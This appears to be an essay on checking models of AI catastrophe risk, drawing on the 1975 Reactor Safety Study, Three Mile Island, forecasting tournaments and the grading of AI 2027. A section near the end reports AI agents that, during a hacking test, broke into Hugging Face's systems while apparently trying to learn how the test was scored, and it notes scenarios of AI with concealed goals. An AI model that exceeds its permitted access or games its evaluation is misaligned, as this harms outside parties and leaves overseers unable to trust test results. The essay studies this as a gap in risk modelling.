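Nobody can backtest a model of a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting for the evidence would defeat the model's purpose. Experts at the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe did not resolve this problem but suggested several partial checks.

*Sensitivity analysis* shows how much the result changes when an input changes. In the earlier example, 100 criminal groups each made 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeeded, and each success caused $50,000 in harm, for a total of $1 million a year. Suppose a regulator would act if the yearly harm reached $3 million.

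| Input | Plausible range | Yearly harm across that range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 80 to 150 | $0.8 million to $1.5 million |
| Damage per success | $30,000 to $120,000 | $0.6 million to $2.4 million |
| Chance of success | 0.5% to 8% | $0.25 million to $4 million |

Only the chance of success can change the decision by itself, so the modeller should study it first. But changing one input at a time can miss combinations that also change the decision. With 150 groups and damage of $120,000, the harm would be $3.6 million, although neither change alone reaches the limit.

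The workshop also discussed *Shapley values*, which divide a total change among the inputs that caused it. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the chance of success, which raises the harm from $1 million to $6 million. If the attempts change first, they add $1 million. If they change second, they add $3 million, because each attempt is then three times as likely to succeed. Their Shapley value is the average, $2 million, which leaves $3 million of the $5 million increase for the chance of success. The modeller can repeat this with each expert's estimates. If the chance of success nearly always has the larger Shapley value, the ranking depends little on which expert is right.

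A stable model can still be wrong, since experts may share a mistake and a sensitivity analysis can only vary what is already in the model. Outside evidence, such as a trial comparing novice hackers with and without AI, can test one part of the model at a time. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model. The order matters because a result that has already shaped the estimate can no longer be used to test it.

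They also recommend keeping a record of every assumption, with the evidence for it and the modeller's confidence in it. One assumption in a cyber model might be that criminals need a skilled programmer for a certain step. If threat reports or an AI company's usage logs show beginners completing that step, whoever maintains the model can use the record to find and revise every number that depended on the assumption. Outside modellers usually lack access to the usage logs.

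Another option is to compare several independent models. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those with a better record, and Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Without past AI catastrophes there is no such record, so the weights would be a matter of judgement. Agreement between the models may still be useful, for example if two models give very different figures for yearly damage but rank the same three safeguards in the same order.

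### Putting numbers on a reactor meltdown

The best historical test of estimating rare disasters is the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400). Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that earlier attempts had gone badly. A 1957 report described the consequences of a major nuclear accident but gave no calculated probability, and some of the experts consulted for it refused to estimate one because a number would suggest that the probability could be known. In the mid-1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year. The lower probability implies that a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, did not publish the work.

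In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to try again with a team of more than 50 people. They started from events such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and used an *event tree* to trace what could happen next as each safety system worked or failed. To find out how a system could fail, they used a *fault tree*, which links the failure back to the faulty parts and human mistakes that could have caused it. The team then combined the probabilities of these smaller failures to estimate the chance that a reactor's core would melt.

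This approach can be used despite the lack of past meltdowns because valves and pumps fail often enough to leave records. But it can badly underestimate the risk if it treats failures as independent when they have a common cause. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in a million attempts. If one failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both, the chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

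The study's summary presented the results with great confidence. According to a press release, someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in 1975 and, after complaints in Congress, appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reviewed a study of reactor accidents. The reviewers found the study's method sound but could not tell whether its estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. The study had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which made the estimate too low, and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made it too high. The reviewers were certain only that the stated margins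 of error were much too narrow, though they could not say by how much. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty.

They also pointed out that no fault tree can be complete. A modeller can at best show that whatever is missing probably adds little risk, and they were not convinced that the study had shown this for fires and earthquakes. About 300 reactor-years of experience without a meltdown ruled out a rate much above one meltdown per 100 reactor-years but could not confirm a far lower one.

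Other reviewers agreed that the margins of error were too small, but were more confident about whether the risk estimate was too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its margins of error 13 times too small.

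In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable, according to a policy statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still encouraged its staff to use the study's method where there were enough data.

### What Three Mile Island showed

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape while the controls indicated that it had closed, and the operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, while many regulators had been more worried about large pipe breaks. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission's historian Thomas Wellock writes that the accident, which destroyed the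 reactor, saved the report. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the commission was using it in licensing and to set research priorities.

The accident supported the study's causal structure. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that regulators were neglecting small coolant losses and operator error, so these causes were not just picked out of an old report in hindsight. But human error is a very broad category, which makes the match less impressive.

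The accident was much weaker evidence for the study's probabilities. One accident in about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States is compatible with any true rate between roughly one per 70 reactor-years and one per 16,000. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the study's estimate for a release of that kind consistent with the accident, but many other estimates would also have been consistent with it.

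This history is encouraging for AI risk models, but Rasmussen's team was studying a machine with a fixed design, whose parts had failure records. Jackson and colleagues note that general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings, where nobody can list the possible failures as confidently.

### Scoring forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. In 2022, 169 specialists and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the predictions. Both groups had thought it unlikely that AI would do as well as it did.

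| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*:

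score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. For the Olympiad result, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6% scores 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score proves little, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Four underestimates of progress look more serious, but they are closer to one mistake than to four because language models improved faster than expected in general.

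The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of existing trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule. Anyone who publishes a model of AI progress should therefore compare its predictions with a plain extrapolation, because a complicated model's extra assumptions are not justified if it predicts no better.

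The institute had also hoped to find out whose views on long-term danger deserved more trust, but it found no meaningful relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. A good record on benchmark questions is therefore not a reason to prefer one person's probability of catastrophe to another's, though this doesn't make the long-term estimates worthless.

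### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, but it contains enough dated figures for readers to grade it. Its authors do this by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. When they published it in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion that June. OpenAI was worth that much by October, so by this measure progress ran at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the prediction.

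AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, with each category of prediction weighted equally. Weighting each prediction equally instead produced an average of 75% and a median of 84%, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

The latest grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts the pace at roughly 70 to 90%. Its authors think the scenario described early 2026 well, when coding became much more automated, but was less accurate about mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario had predicted it would. The public also paid less attention to AI than predicted, at least in the survey the authors had chosen as their measure.

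The rise from 65% does not show that AI sped up, because the new grading dropped some older predictions. These included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, when progress on a leading coding test was well behind the predicted pace. The authors also grade their own predictions, though they publish their misses. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had expected slower progress, also finds that many of the specific predictions were close to what happened.

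This is a good record for such a detailed story. But most of the predictions the authors have graded so far continue trends that were visible in 2025. The disputed part of *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research, comes later, so being nearly on schedule so far is only modest evidence for it.

### An attack without a human attacker

An unexpected event can show whether a model left something out. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

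None of SaferAI's nine cyber models included this, because they all begin with human attackers. Jackson and colleagues had identified the same gap in older methods for measuring cyber risk, which were built for threats from people and do not treat an AI system as an attacker in its own right. The security levels used in *AI 2027* are also based on human attackers, such as criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the August update says it is unclear how to count AI agents in that scheme. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against such agents.

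Less numerical work did better at covering risks that come from AI systems themselves. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario includes AI systems with concealed goals, and the 272 experts in the Delphi study rated the danger of AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Jackson and colleagues also describe a method that looks for hazards by starting from an AI system's abilities and what it has access to, so the analysis doesn't have to begin with a human attacker.

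The incident doesn't refute SaferAI's estimates, which covered only people misusing AI, but it is an example of a risk that their total would leave out. To include that risk, modelers would have to count AI agents as extra attackers and also estimate how often agents attack when nobody has asked them to. Benchmarks of hacking skill don't measure that rate, and it can't be estimated from a single incident.

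### Do numbers mislead?

Critics of risk models object that a precise figure makes a guess look like a measurement. Some participants in the workshop doubted that detailed models were justified when the data were so poor, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. The summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*, for example, did not adequately explain how uncertain the probabilities were, though it was the part that most politicians and members of the public read.

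Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which they cannot do with words such as "significant risk". In their own study of ransomware, the human experts disagreed much more about how AI would change the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success, and the disagreement grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. Researchers who want to improve the model can therefore start with the estimates that varied most.

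The reactor study also supports this reply. It exposed a valve problem that contributed most to the meltdown risk in one type of reactor, and operators had dealt with it by the time of the 1978 review. After the review, researchers began new work on earthquakes, fires and human error. But critics could have identified the study's weaknesses sooner. Lewis and colleagues found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check them, so publishing numbers helps only if readers can also see how the modellers reached them.

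Whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable depends on how the model is used. In 1979 the commission allowed its staff to use the study's estimates to compare reactor designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could use a risk model to choose between two safeguards if the errors were likely to affect both in much the same way. It could not use the model to claim that its product would cause less than $1 billion of harm a year, because Jackson and colleagues list determining whether such a total is too low, about right or too high as an unsolved problem.
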